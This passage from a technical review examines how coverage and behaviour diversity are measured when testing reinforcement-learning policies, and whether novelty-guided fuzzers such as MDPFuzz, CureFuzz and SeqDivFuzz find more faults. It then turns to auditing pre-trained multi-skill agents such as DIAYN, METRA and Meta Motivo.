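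Fixing the randomness leaves out the other trajectories that the same test could produce, which may belong in different cells. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, the journal version of this work by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, also runs tests with the randomness left in, and uses those runs to define a general behaviour space that needs no knowledge of the task. For example, a tester could run each test 20 times and use the share of failures and the spread of rewards as descriptors, though the paper's definition may differ. These two descriptors can be calculated in the same way whether the policy controls a taxi or a spacecraft.

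The journal version again compares two quality-diversity methods with an existing policy-testing framework in three environments. It concludes that quality-diversity search improves the diversity of faults "without significantly reducing fault discovery". The 2024 version made the stronger claim that the search also improved fault detection. The journal version also reports that the search doesn't necessarily need descriptors from an expert, and it examines how the results depend on the number of runs per test. At 20 runs per test, a budget of 5,000 episodes allows only 250 different tests.

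### Who chooses the descriptor

In most of this work, the researcher chooses the descriptors by hand, and the coverage figure depends heavily on that choice. The table shows four invented runs of one MountainCar policy, all of which reach the flag.

| Run | Leftmost position | Steps to the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.88 | 118 |
| 2 | −0.96 | 112 |
| 3 | −1.07 | 107 |
| 4 | −1.20 (the wall) | 115 |

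Suppose the tester describes each run by its leftmost position and divides the range from −1.2 to −0.4 into eight intervals. The four runs fill four of them, so coverage is 50%. If the tester instead uses the number of steps, with ten intervals of 20 steps each, all four runs fall in the 101–120 interval and coverage is 10%.

The number of steps is also a bad choice if hitting the wall is dangerous, because run 4 falls in the same cell as the three safe runs, and a report based on steps wouldn't show that anything unusual happened. More tests wouldn't help, since any other run that hits the wall and takes between 101 and 120 steps would also land in that cell. The oracle could still catch the collision, but only if the tester had included a check for it, and a tester who overlooks a danger when choosing descriptors may well overlook it when writing the oracle too.

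Leftmost position isn't a perfect choice either. Under the MountainCar formulas, a car can build up enough speed to reach the flag only if it first backs up past about −0.8. If the tester also records whether the car reached the flag, there are 16 cells, but four are impossible to fill, so no test suite can exceed 75% coverage. A tester who doesn't know the physics might spend a long time trying to fill those four.

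Adding descriptors can remedy an omission, but each one multiplies the number of cells, as extra variables do on a state grid. One variant of MAP-Elites fixes the number of cells in advance by spreading that many centre points through the descriptor space and assigning each episode to the nearest one. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* measures coverage this way, with 512 or 1,024 cells depending on the task. However, if the possible behaviours occupy only a small part of the space, they will fall into a few cells and most of the others will stay empty.

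*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) suggests replacing cells with the average distance between neighbouring descriptors when there are many dimensions. As with neural coverage (NLC), adding a test can lower this average, so it isn't really a measure of coverage.

### Learning the descriptors from data

Grillotti and Cully (2021) argue in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* that hand-chosen descriptors limit what a search looks for. If the descriptor is the final position of an object that a robot pushes, the search looks for varied final positions and ignores different paths to the same position.

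Their algorithm, AURORA, learns the descriptors instead. It records raw data from each run, such as camera images or the full path of an object, and compresses the data into a few numbers. It can do this with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code and reconstruct the original from it. The code becomes the descriptor. AURORA alternates between searching for new behaviours and retraining the autoencoder on the behaviours it has found, and it retrains less often as the search continues.

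In three simulated robot tasks, AURORA performed about as well as searches with hand-chosen descriptors, and the behaviours it found varied in more ways. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also found that replacing predefined descriptors with AURORA's reduced performance only slightly. Both studies searched over policies, so they show that learned descriptors can guide a search, but not that these descriptors help expose faults in a fixed policy.

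Learned descriptors make a poor basis for a coverage percentage. Each time AURORA retrains its autoencoder, all the descriptors change and have to be recomputed. Two runs on the same task can also end up with descriptors on different scales. AURORA has no fixed grid and adjusts the minimum distance between stored behaviours during a run, so the number of stored behaviours depends partly on that adjustment. A tester could freeze the autoencoder before comparing test suites, but the frozen autoencoder might compress unfamiliar behaviours badly.

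Researchers still use hand-chosen descriptors to evaluate methods that learn their own. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), one such method, reports coverage as the percentage of a hand-coded behaviour space that its solutions fill.

Learning the descriptors doesn't guarantee that they will include the dangerous differences. An autoencoder learns to keep whatever helps it reconstruct most of the data. If a robot brushes against a person for two steps out of 200, omitting the contact from the code hardly affects the reconstruction, so the autoencoder may well leave it out. An engineer who knew that contact was dangerous could add it as a descriptor.

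### Grouping trajectories into clusters

Several studies of policy testing skip descriptors and use a clustering algorithm to group similar trajectories. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) pools the failures from all the methods it compares and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into k clusters around k central points. Coverage here means the share of clusters that contain at least one of a method's failures. The study also reports entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread:

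entropy = −(sum over clusters of p × log₂ p)

where p is the share of the method's failures in a cluster. Suppose two methods each find 40 failures and reach all four clusters. If one method has ten failures in each, its entropy is 2, the maximum for four clusters. If the other has 37 in one cluster and one in each of the rest, its entropy is about 0.5. Coverage is 100% for both.

The study clusters both the failing environment settings and the trajectories, because different settings can lead to much the same crash. Some comparisons don't measure variety in behaviour. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2026), for example, compares methods by the diversity of their test cases and the effort needed to find a first failure.

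*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) compresses the failing trajectories with principal component analysis and then treats each k-means cluster as a distinct type of failure. This is risky because k-means divides the data into k groups whether or not there are k kinds of failure. The 2023 study chooses k by checking how well separated the clusters are, but this check needs at least two clusters, so it cannot show that all the failures are of one kind.

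The clusters in the denominator come only from failures that at least one method found, so a method can score 100% even if all the methods missed some type of failure. Adding another method to the comparison can also change the clusters, and therefore every method's score.

*DreamTest* (2026) shows that the number of clusters, k, can change which testing method reaches the most clusters. It compares several ways of finding failures, each limited to 50 runs in the full simulator, and repeats the analysis for values of k from 2 to 40. On DonkeyCar, a driving simulator, several competing methods reach more clusters than DreamTest when k is small, but DreamTest leads when k is large.

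## Does steering tests towards the unexplored find more faults?

Quality-diversity search steers testing towards behaviour that a policy hasn't yet shown. Fuzzers, which run a program on many automatically altered inputs to find ones that break it, can do this too, usually without a grid. Many use coverage to guide testing, and a fuzzer for policies needs a measure of novelty to guide it.

Steering a fuzzer towards novel tests can help only if those tests are more likely to expose faults than the ones it would otherwise have run, and if the gain outweighs the time spent measuring novelty. The clearest evidence on both points comes from the fuzzer MDPFuzz, because researchers have run it with and without its coverage measure.

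### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

Pang, Yuan and Wang, who also proposed neural coverage (NLC), published MDPFuzz in 2022. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* sets out the algorithm, which works like this:

1. The fuzzer samples start states at random, runs the policy from each one and puts them in a pool.
2. It picks a start state from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity.
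3. It changes that state slightly and runs the policy from the changed version.
4. If the run fails, it records the changed state as a failure.
5. If the run passes, it adds the changed state to the pool when the policy earned less reward than before, or when the trajectory was unfamiliar.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

Sensitivity measures how much a small random change, Δs, affects the reward:

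sensitivity(s) = |reward from s − reward from (s + Δs)|

The fuzzer picks each state with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If a pool holds three states with sensitivities of 2, 6 and 12, the fuzzer picks them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Measuring sensitivity takes an extra run of the policy for every state that enters the pool.

The coverage part is the test for unfamiliar trajectories. For a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, MDPFuzz computes

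density = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) ÷ p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) ÷ p(s₁)] × …

Here p(s) is high if earlier trajectories often passed close to state s, and p(s, s′) is high if they often went from near s to near s′ in one step. Each fraction therefore measures how typical the next state is, given the current one. MDPFuzz estimates p(s) and p(s, s′) with two Gaussian mixture models, which approximate a distribution as a sum of several bell-shaped distributions (ten in the original experiments). A trajectory counts as unfamiliar if its density is below a threshold, usually 0.01. The fuzzer then updates both models, so that similar trajectories will have a higher density in future.

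The invented example below shows what the coverage rule adds. The agent earned a reward of −110 from the original MountainCar start state, and the fuzzer tries four altered versions of that state.

| Reward | Density | Result | With coverage | Without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −118 | 40 | Pass | Add to pool | Add to pool |
| −106 | 0.0001 | Pass | Add to pool | Discard |
| −108 | 25 | Pass | Discard | Discard |
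| −200 | 3 | Fail | Record failure | Record failure |

Only the second row differs. Coverage-guided search keeps a test on which the policy did slightly better than before, because the test's unfamiliar path may lead to a fault.

The density formula is a crude measure of familiarity because it multiplies so many numbers. If every factor is 0.9, the product over 200 steps is less than one in a billion. If every factor is 1.1, it is about 190 million (densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1). In the replication, most values were close to either zero or infinity, and raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. In practice, the formula sorts trajectories into two groups and gives little information about how unfamiliar each one is.

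### The original claim and the replication

Pang and colleagues tested MDPFuzz on four tasks: ACAS Xu (collision avoidance for aircraft), Bipedal Walker, driving in the CARLA simulator, and cooperative navigation, in which several agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. They gave the fuzzer 12 hours on each task, with and without coverage, and reported that it found more faults with coverage.

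The replicators found serious bugs in the published code. For cooperative navigation, the pool stored references to the start states instead of copies. The simulator changed those states as each episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, and altering a final state tends to produce a very short run. For Bipedal Walker, the lines that ensured each alteration changed something were disabled, and about a fifth of the alterations changed nothing.

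The published code included a coverage-free version only for Bipedal Walker, and that version still computed every density without using it, so it lost the main advantage of dropping coverage, which is speed. When the replicators asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested making them in the same way. The replicators suspect that the 2022 experiments did this too, which would help explain why coverage performed better.

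After repairing the code, the replicators repeated the timed comparison. The coverage-free fuzzer found more failures on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. On those three, it generally needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full MDPFuzz ran in 12. When the replicators left the bugs unfixed for cooperative navigation, they got a result like the original, which suggests the bugs were already there in 2022.

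The replicators then reimplemented both versions from the published algorithm and added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Taxi and a comparison with random testing. They gave each method 5,000 tests per task, including 1,000 random ones to fill the fuzzers' pools, and ran everything five times (three for CARLA). Because the number of tests was fixed, a faster method had no advantage, so any difference comes from how well the method chooses tests.

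The coverage-free fuzzer found 175% more failures than the coverage-guided one on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, with no clear difference on the other five tasks. Computing densities also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator is slow. The replicators tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, but none made coverage worthwhile.

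These results are stronger evidence that coverage didn't help than that it did harm. The coverage-free fuzzer's results on ACAS Xu varied a lot from run to run. On CARLA, coverage did better with the repaired code and worse with the new code, but each comparison used only three runs. The replication also counts failing tests rather than separate faults.

The rest of MDPFuzz did seem to work. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so favouring sensitive states and low rewards usually led to more failures. Coverage added nothing, probably because it fills the pool with tests that are unusual but pass, and the fuzzer then uses part of its budget to alter them.

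Lunar Lander was the exception, where all three methods performed about equally. The replicators ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starting points and found that about 0.5% failed, with many of the failures concentrated in one corner of the input space. Neither fuzzer exploited this pattern, although a guided search should do well there.

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more varied ones. In t-SNE projections of the failing inputs for CARLA and cooperative navigation, random testing's failures were widely scattered, while those of both fuzzers were clustered. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from projections, and CARLA's inputs have 406 dimensions.

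### Curiosity and early stopping

Two later fuzzers build on MDPFuzz but drop its density formula. CureFuzz, from He and colleagues, measures novelty by training one neural network to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network on the states that tests visit. The trained network tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar states, so the size of the error serves as a novelty score. CureFuzz balances this score against the chance of finding failures when it decides which input to alter next.

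SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is designed to save simulator time. At set points during an episode, a pre-trained network compares the states so far with earlier sequences. If the new sequence is too similar to earlier ones, SeqDivFuzz abandons the episode and starts another test. It could therefore abandon an episode that was about to fail. For example, a MountainCar policy might follow a familiar path for 100 steps before it makes the mistake that causes the failure.

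In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) credit CureFuzz with improving the detection of varied crashes and SeqDivFuzz with making fuzzing more effective and efficient. But they note that researchers had tested such methods with different settings, tasks and measures, and had often left out random testing. They therefore compared the methods under the same conditions.

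### Six methods with the same 12 hours

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, the quality-diversity method of Mazouni and colleagues, and G-Model, which generates tests with a diffusion model. They gave each method 12 hours on each of three tasks and repeated every experiment five times. The policies were fairly reliable, failing 1.1% of random tests on MountainCar, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA. To rule out impossible tests, they counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy passed the same test.

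The table gives the average number of failures, which the study calls "unique crashes", and the share of tests that produced one.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Quality-diversity | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
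| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, though it beat random testing by only 2% on MountainCar. Random testing came second on MountainCar and BipedalWalker and found far more failures there than CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz.

The CARLA ranking is less certain. Kang and colleagues conclude that good guidance becomes critical on complex tasks, partly because the quality-diversity method rose to second place there. But it averaged 195 failures with a standard deviation of about 133 across the five runs, so its lead over random testing's average of 157 could easily be due to chance. MDPFuzz's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 160.

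The number of failures is the number of tests multiplied by the failure rate per test. The table separates these two factors for BipedalWalker, with random testing set to 1, to show why each method did well or badly.

| Method | Tests run | Failures per test | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 0.81 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Quality-diversity | 0.30 | 3.08 | 0.91 |
| G-Model | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
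| CureFuzz | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 0.017 | 0.73 | 0.012 |

MDPFuzz beat random testing because its tests failed more often. Kang and colleagues attribute its success largely to speed, but speed can't explain this result, since MDPFuzz ran fewer tests than random testing on all three tasks. Speed does explain why it beat the quality-diversity method on BipedalWalker, where that method had the highest failure rate, 5.56%, but ran only about a third as many tests as MDPFuzz. A team with a slow simulator might therefore prefer quality-diversity search, although on CARLA, which is slow, MDPFuzz also had the higher failure rate.

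SeqDivFuzz's total of 97 is weaker evidence against novelty than it appears, because most of the shortfall came from running so few tests. It ran a sixtieth as many as random testing, but its failure rate per test was only about a quarter lower. Kang and colleagues argue that its reliance on state coverage gave it poor guidance, citing the MDPFuzz replication and the study by Trujillo and colleagues. However, Trujillo and colleagues studied neuron coverage, and the figures in the table suggest that the main problem was slowness.

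CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also ran out of inputs to test before the 12 hours were up. Both discard starting inputs aggressively, and they stopped within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures on BipedalWalker in every run, which is also the number of starting inputs Kang and colleagues supplied. This suggests that CureFuzz retires each input after its first failure. If so, it stopped at 1,000 because it had no inputs left, and the total is little evidence of whether curiosity is a good guide.

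The failure rates are a fairer basis for judging the guidance, and they show little advantage for novelty. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz both had higher rates than random testing on MountainCar but lower ones on BipedalWalker and CARLA.

### Did the winning fuzzer use coverage?

MDPFuzz's win in the totals may not be evidence for coverage, even though coverage was its main selling point. Kang and colleagues don't state whether their version used it. They ran the 2024 replication's updated fuzzer, which can run with or without coverage. They say they chose it because simpler fuzzing had often outperformed the coverage-guided original, which suggests that they left coverage out.

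Measuring coverage can also make testing much slower. In experiments by Lin, Meng and Zheng, MDPFuzz with coverage took roughly six to ten times as long per test as random testing on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. On Humanoid, a simulated robot whose start state has 47 adjustable numbers, the density calculation took about 553 seconds for a single test. Preparing the 2,000 tests that the fuzzer needed would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched coverage off for that task.

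The version of MDPFuzz that Kang and colleagues ran was much faster than this. On MountainCar it completed 71% as many tests as random testing in the same 12 hours, so each test took only about 1.4 times as long. The extra runs for measuring sensitivity could explain that difference, but a full density calculation would probably have taken far longer, so coverage was very probably switched off. The win is evidence for favouring sensitive states and low rewards, and it fits the replication's finding that MDPFuzz does well without its coverage model.

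Neither CureFuzz nor SeqDivFuzz was tested with its novelty measure switched off, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of novelty as the replication did. The fuzzers differ in too many other ways, including how they choose inputs and when they discard them.

### Many crashes, few kinds of crash

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the starting input or the trajectory differs. A BipedalWalker input consists of 15 continuous numbers, so almost any change produces a different input, and the rule removes little more than exact repeats. Kang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a car might hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, such as misjudgment in one case and a slow response in the other. This can happen, but the rule also counts crashes separately when they have the same cause, so the 11,945 "unique" crashes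 could come from a handful of faults.

The study's diversity scores are a better measure of how varied the failures are. The researchers used the clustering method from *The Pursuit of Diversity* to count groups of similar failing inputs (input diversity) and groups of similar failing trajectories (output diversity).

| Method | BipedalWalker, input | BipedalWalker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
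|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

On MountainCar, every method scored 2.0 for output diversity. Two is probably the lowest score that this clustering can give.

On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz made the robot fall on many kinds of terrain, but the falls were much alike. The paper's table of results gives it an input diversity of 8.0 and an output diversity of 2.0, the joint lowest. The abstract and the discussion of the results contradict the table. According to the abstract, methods such as SeqDivFuzz excel at finding diverse crash behaviours, and the discussion gives SeqDivFuzz the highest output diversity, with a score of 8. A later passage agrees with the table.

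The statistical tests don't support the abstract's claim either. Over the three tasks combined, Kang and colleagues found no significant differences in input diversity. For output diversity, random testing was in the top group with G-Model and the quality-diversity method, above MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz.

The most favourable result for novelty is on CARLA, where SeqDivFuzz's 77 failures fell into 8.4 output clusters on average and MDPFuzz's 291 fell into only two, although SeqDivFuzz's score varied a lot between runs. The comparison on BipedalWalker is unfair to SeqDivFuzz, because 97 failures are much less likely to reach many clusters than 8,026 are.

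Kang and colleagues also judged the failures by how useful they were for repairing the BipedalWalker policy. They retrained the policy on each method's failures in turn, running all six methods again each time. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures led every method to find fewer new failures, with reductions of between 2% and 80%. Random testing found 48% more failures after the policy was retrained on CureFuzz's failures.

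This seems to favour variety over quantity, but it depends on very small counts. Retraining on failures from random testing or MDPFuzz also reduced the totals for every method except SeqDivFuzz, whose total rose from 85 to 98 in one case and 105 in the other. On 1,000 random tests, the policy retrained on SeqDivFuzz's failures still failed 1.6%, the same rate as before.

### Spreading the tests and starting where the task is hard

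A tester can also explore without looking at the policy's behaviour. Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing, which spreads test inputs evenly over the input space but begins in the region where the task looks hardest. In Cart Pole, the tests start with the cart far from the centre and the pole already tilting and moving. They call this failure-based testing because it relies on a guess about where failures are.

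The method chooses each new input one number at a time, by looking for the largest gap left by the inputs it has already tried. Suppose an input has a single number between 0 and 1, and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint, 0.55, is 0.25 away from both, but 0 is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, so the next test will be at or near 0. The method therefore tends to try the edges first. If the hardest cases are in the middle, as the researchers expected for Mountain Car, the tester can rearrange the range so that the method tries the middle first.

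The experiment used well-trained policies that failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. It measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 (coverage off) |
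| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Prior Random Testing needed between 58% and 87% fewer tests than random testing. On Humanoid, its advantage over CureFuzz and the quality-diversity method wasn't statistically significant, because the results varied so much.

On Cart Pole, MDPFuzz needed nearly five times as many tests as random testing. Every passing test there earns the same reward, 500, so an alteration that still passes can never lower the reward, and sensitivity is zero unless the small change causes a failure. The fuzzer was therefore guided almost entirely by the density rule, which favors novel tests. The focus on novelty may not be the only cause, since small alterations to passing tests also keep the search close to places where the policy already works.

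On Mountain Car, low-reward tests surround the failures, so reward is an excellent guide, and MDPFuzz found a failure after an average of 96 tests. However, that average can't include the 2,000 random passing tests that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz started from. At 56 failures per 100,000 tests, 2,000 random tests would have about a 67% chance of finding a failure.

Prior Random Testing may succeed because of its even spread of inputs, its guess about where the task is hard, or both. The experiments don't test the even spread alone, so they can't show how much exploration contributed. The guess probably mattered most on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where the failures lay towards the edges, as guessed. On Mountain Car the guess was slightly off, since the failures were near position −0.3 rather than −0.5, and the method needed more than six times as many tests as on the other two.

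Finding the first failure quickly is also a different goal from finding many failures. On Cart Pole, the quality-diversity search found many failures by concentrating on tests near the ones it had already found. But it missed a separate group of failures at the left end of the track, and Lin and colleagues report that more tests would be unlikely to help. A search that stays near known failures may never reach a second fault, which is a better argument for exploring widely than any of the failure totals.

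### Coverage and progress in language-model agents

A result from training language-model agents shows that coverage can be a useful guide even when it is a poor measure. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, among other tasks. The agent attempts each chore eight times, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. If all eight fail, they earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. In that case alone, the researchers ranked the attempts by

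observation coverage = (steps that led to an observation new to that attempt) ÷ (all steps in the attempt)

Rewarding attempts that explored more raised the success rate from 86.7% to 92.2% with one training algorithm and a small model. Shuffling the coverage scores among the failed attempts lowered it to 78.1%, so the gain depended on rewarding the attempts that had actually explored more.

To test whether failed attempts with higher coverage had come closer to succeeding, the researchers took 246 pairs of failed attempts, one with higher coverage and one with lower, and let each attempt continue for another 25 steps. Of the higher-coverage attempts, 11 succeeded (4.47%), compared with 8 of the others (3.25%), a difference that isn't statistically significant. The researchers also calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after adjusting for others,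 between coverage and progress through the steps of the chore, and they describe it as marginal.

Coverage worked best as a fallback. With the simplest of the three training algorithms, using coverage all the time lowered the ALFWorld success rate from 72.8% to 68.3%, while using it only when every attempt failed raised the rate to 74.5%. A fuzzer could follow a similar rule, using reward where it varies between passing tests and novelty only where it doesn't. MDPFuzz's result on Cart Pole isn't encouraging, and the ALFWorld experiments can't show whether novelty helps find faults, because they measured progress at a task.

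## How is coverage measured for an agent pre-trained to have many skills?

The fuzzers in those comparisons varied only start states and environments, because each policy had a single task. Other agents train in a simulator without any task reward, before anyone has chosen a task for them. Such an agent learns a policy with two inputs, the state and a skill code z, which is a number or list of numbers that selects a behaviour. The same network might make a simulated robot run forwards with one code and hop backwards with another.

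Researchers call this unsupervised pre-training, and the policy with the code z held fixed a skill. Someone with a task can later pick a suitable code, train a controller that switches between codes, or train the network further. An auditor testing the finished agent therefore has to consider its behavior under every code, including those nobody has used yet.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

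DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*, trains skills to be recognisable from the states they visit. It works like this:

1. The program picks a skill at random, with every skill equally likely, and the agent follows it for a whole episode.
2. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates q(z | s), the probability that skill z led there.
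3. The agent earns a reward for each state: reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking skill z.
4. The program trains the policy to earn more of this reward and the discriminator to guess better, then repeats.

With 50 skills, p(z) is 0.02. A state earns zero if the discriminator assigns the right skill a probability of 0.02, 3.2 if it assigns 0.5, and 3.9 if it assigns 1.

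The reward comes from a broader objective:

objective = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

S, A and Z stand for the state, the action and the skill. H is entropy, which measures unpredictability, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps predict another. On the right-hand side, H(Z) is highest when all skills are equally likely. H(Z | S) is low when the skill is easy to infer from the state. H(A | S, Z) is high when each skill acts as randomly as it can. This pushes the skills apart, because two random skills in the same area would soon visit the same states.

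On a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, several skills reached the flag without receiving a reward for it, and other skills never reached it. Most of the successful skills backed up the left hill first, while others started forwards, rolled back and turned round. A simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run in both directions, do flips and fall over.

A fall is usually a fault in an ordinary policy, but DIAYN's training objective may reward it because it is easy to recognise as a skill. The auditor therefore can't derive the test oracle from that objective, and has to decide separately which behaviours are unacceptable under any skill code.

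### Skills that travel far

Once the discriminator is certain, a DIAYN skill gains nothing by becoming more different. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, argue that methods based on mutual information often end up with simple, static behaviours for this reason. Their own method rewards distance. It learns a function φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, and pays the agent for moving in the direction of its code:

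reward = (φ(next state) − φ(state)) · z

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose φ moves from (3, 1) to (3.8, 1.5) in one step. The reward is 0.8 if z is (1, 0), 0.5 if z is (0, 1) and −0.8 if z is (−1, 0). Over a whole episode the intermediate points cancel, so the total reward depends only on how far φ moved along z between the first state and the last.

Making φ larger would be an easy way to increase the reward, so training requires φ to change by at most 1 between states one step apart. The distance between two states under φ then can't exceed the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. The agent gets the most reward by reaching states that take many steps to reach. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Park and colleagues used codes with two numbers, and φ came to track the robot's position on the floor, so each code was in effect a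 direction to run in.

This objective has a drawback for safety. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that it produces skills that move as fast as possible, which may be undesirable. Hussonnois et al. (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, write that distance-maximising methods tend to produce dangerous or unaligned skills because they ignore the context in which the agent acts.

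### Choosing a skill with a prompt

A DIAYN code is only a label, so a user has to run a skill to find out what it does. A behavioural foundation model instead computes the code from the user's description of a task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) says these models learn a repertoire of policies without task rewards and can retrieve one as soon as a user supplies a reward function.

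Meta Motivo, from Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, controls a simulated human body this way. One of its networks, B, converts a state into a list of numbers in the same space as z. The user can then give three kinds of prompt:

- For a reward function, z is the average of reward(s) × B(s) over a sample of states.
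- For a pose to reach, z is B(pose).
- For a motion to imitate, z is the average of B over the frames of the motion.

Training also pushed the policies towards 8,902 recorded human motions, about 29 hours of them. Tirinzoni and colleagues argue that without such guidance, training produces many varied policies that may have little to do with useful tasks, especially for a body this complex and unstable.

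The tests of Meta Motivo used 45 reward functions, 50 poses and 990 motions that it hadn't trained on. The main version reached 48% of the poses and tracked 83% of the motions, while a much larger version reached 66% and tracked 84%. Meta Motivo had trouble with movements on the ground, and some of its falling and standing looked unnatural. These tests measure how well the agent carries out prompted tasks, but they don't cover harmful behaviour under codes other than those produced by the test prompts.

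Later models have been run on real robots. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ran one on a Unitree G1 humanoid. *CrossBFM* (2026) uses a single space of codes for several humanoids, so each code has to be tested on every humanoid. *CrossBFM*'s quantitative tests on one real robot used five motion clips, nine poses and three reward functions, a tiny sample of the possible prompts.

### Counting the ground that the skills reach

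Papers on skill discovery regularly report "state coverage", but they use it to judge training. Park and colleagues measure it for the Ant robot by dividing the floor into 1 × 1 squares and counting the squares the robot enters. They report three versions of the score, which differ in the trajectories included.

| Score | Trajectories counted |
|---|---|
| Policy coverage | 48 episodes of the current policy, each with a randomly chosen skill and no randomness in the actions |
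| Queue coverage | The latest 100,000 training trajectories |
| Total coverage | Every training trajectory so far |

Total coverage can include places that the finished policy no longer visits under any code. Of the three measures, policy coverage comes closest to testing the finished agent.

Other papers use variants of the same idea. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) and *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) count distinct coordinates. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) also runs 48 random skills, but reports the fraction of grid cells they visit within a fixed area. For Ant, this area extends 30 units in each direction from the origin, so it would contain 3,600 cells if each were 1 × 1.

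Suppose 48 skills reach 900 of those cells, or 25%, and after more pre-training, 48 skills reach 1,800, or 50%. The agent has learned to go to more places, but nobody has tested it more thoroughly, since both figures come from 48 episodes. If anything, the auditor now has more behaviour to check. An agent can therefore score low because it has few skills, or score high while many of its skills remain untested.

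The score also ignores most of what the robot does. Ant's state has 29 numbers, and the score uses only two. A robot that slides across a square upside down counts the same as one that crosses it on its feet. An agent that took 50 different postures without leaving its starting square would score 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge this choice and say their two-number code can capture running in all directions without covering every leg pose.

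For an audit, the numerator has to count tests that someone has run and judged with an oracle, and the denominator has to include the codes as well as the states. A test case, which for an ordinary policy was a start state and a random key, becomes

x = (start state, environment, random key, schedule of skill codes)

The schedule says which code the policy receives at each step.

### Fifty skills and one switch

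In both DIAYN and METRA, the agent keeps the same code for a whole training episode, but the code often changes when the skills are used. For DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues trained controllers that picked a new skill every 10 steps in one task and every 100 in another. For METRA, Park and colleagues trained controllers that did so every 25 or 50 steps. When they used METRA to reach a goal directly, they recomputed the code at every step for the locomotion tasks.

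A skill that starts in the middle of an episode begins in whatever state the previous skill left the agent. A robot may stand up or run safely when it starts from rest, yet fall if it receives the code for standing while running at full speed. Testing each skill separately would miss this failure.

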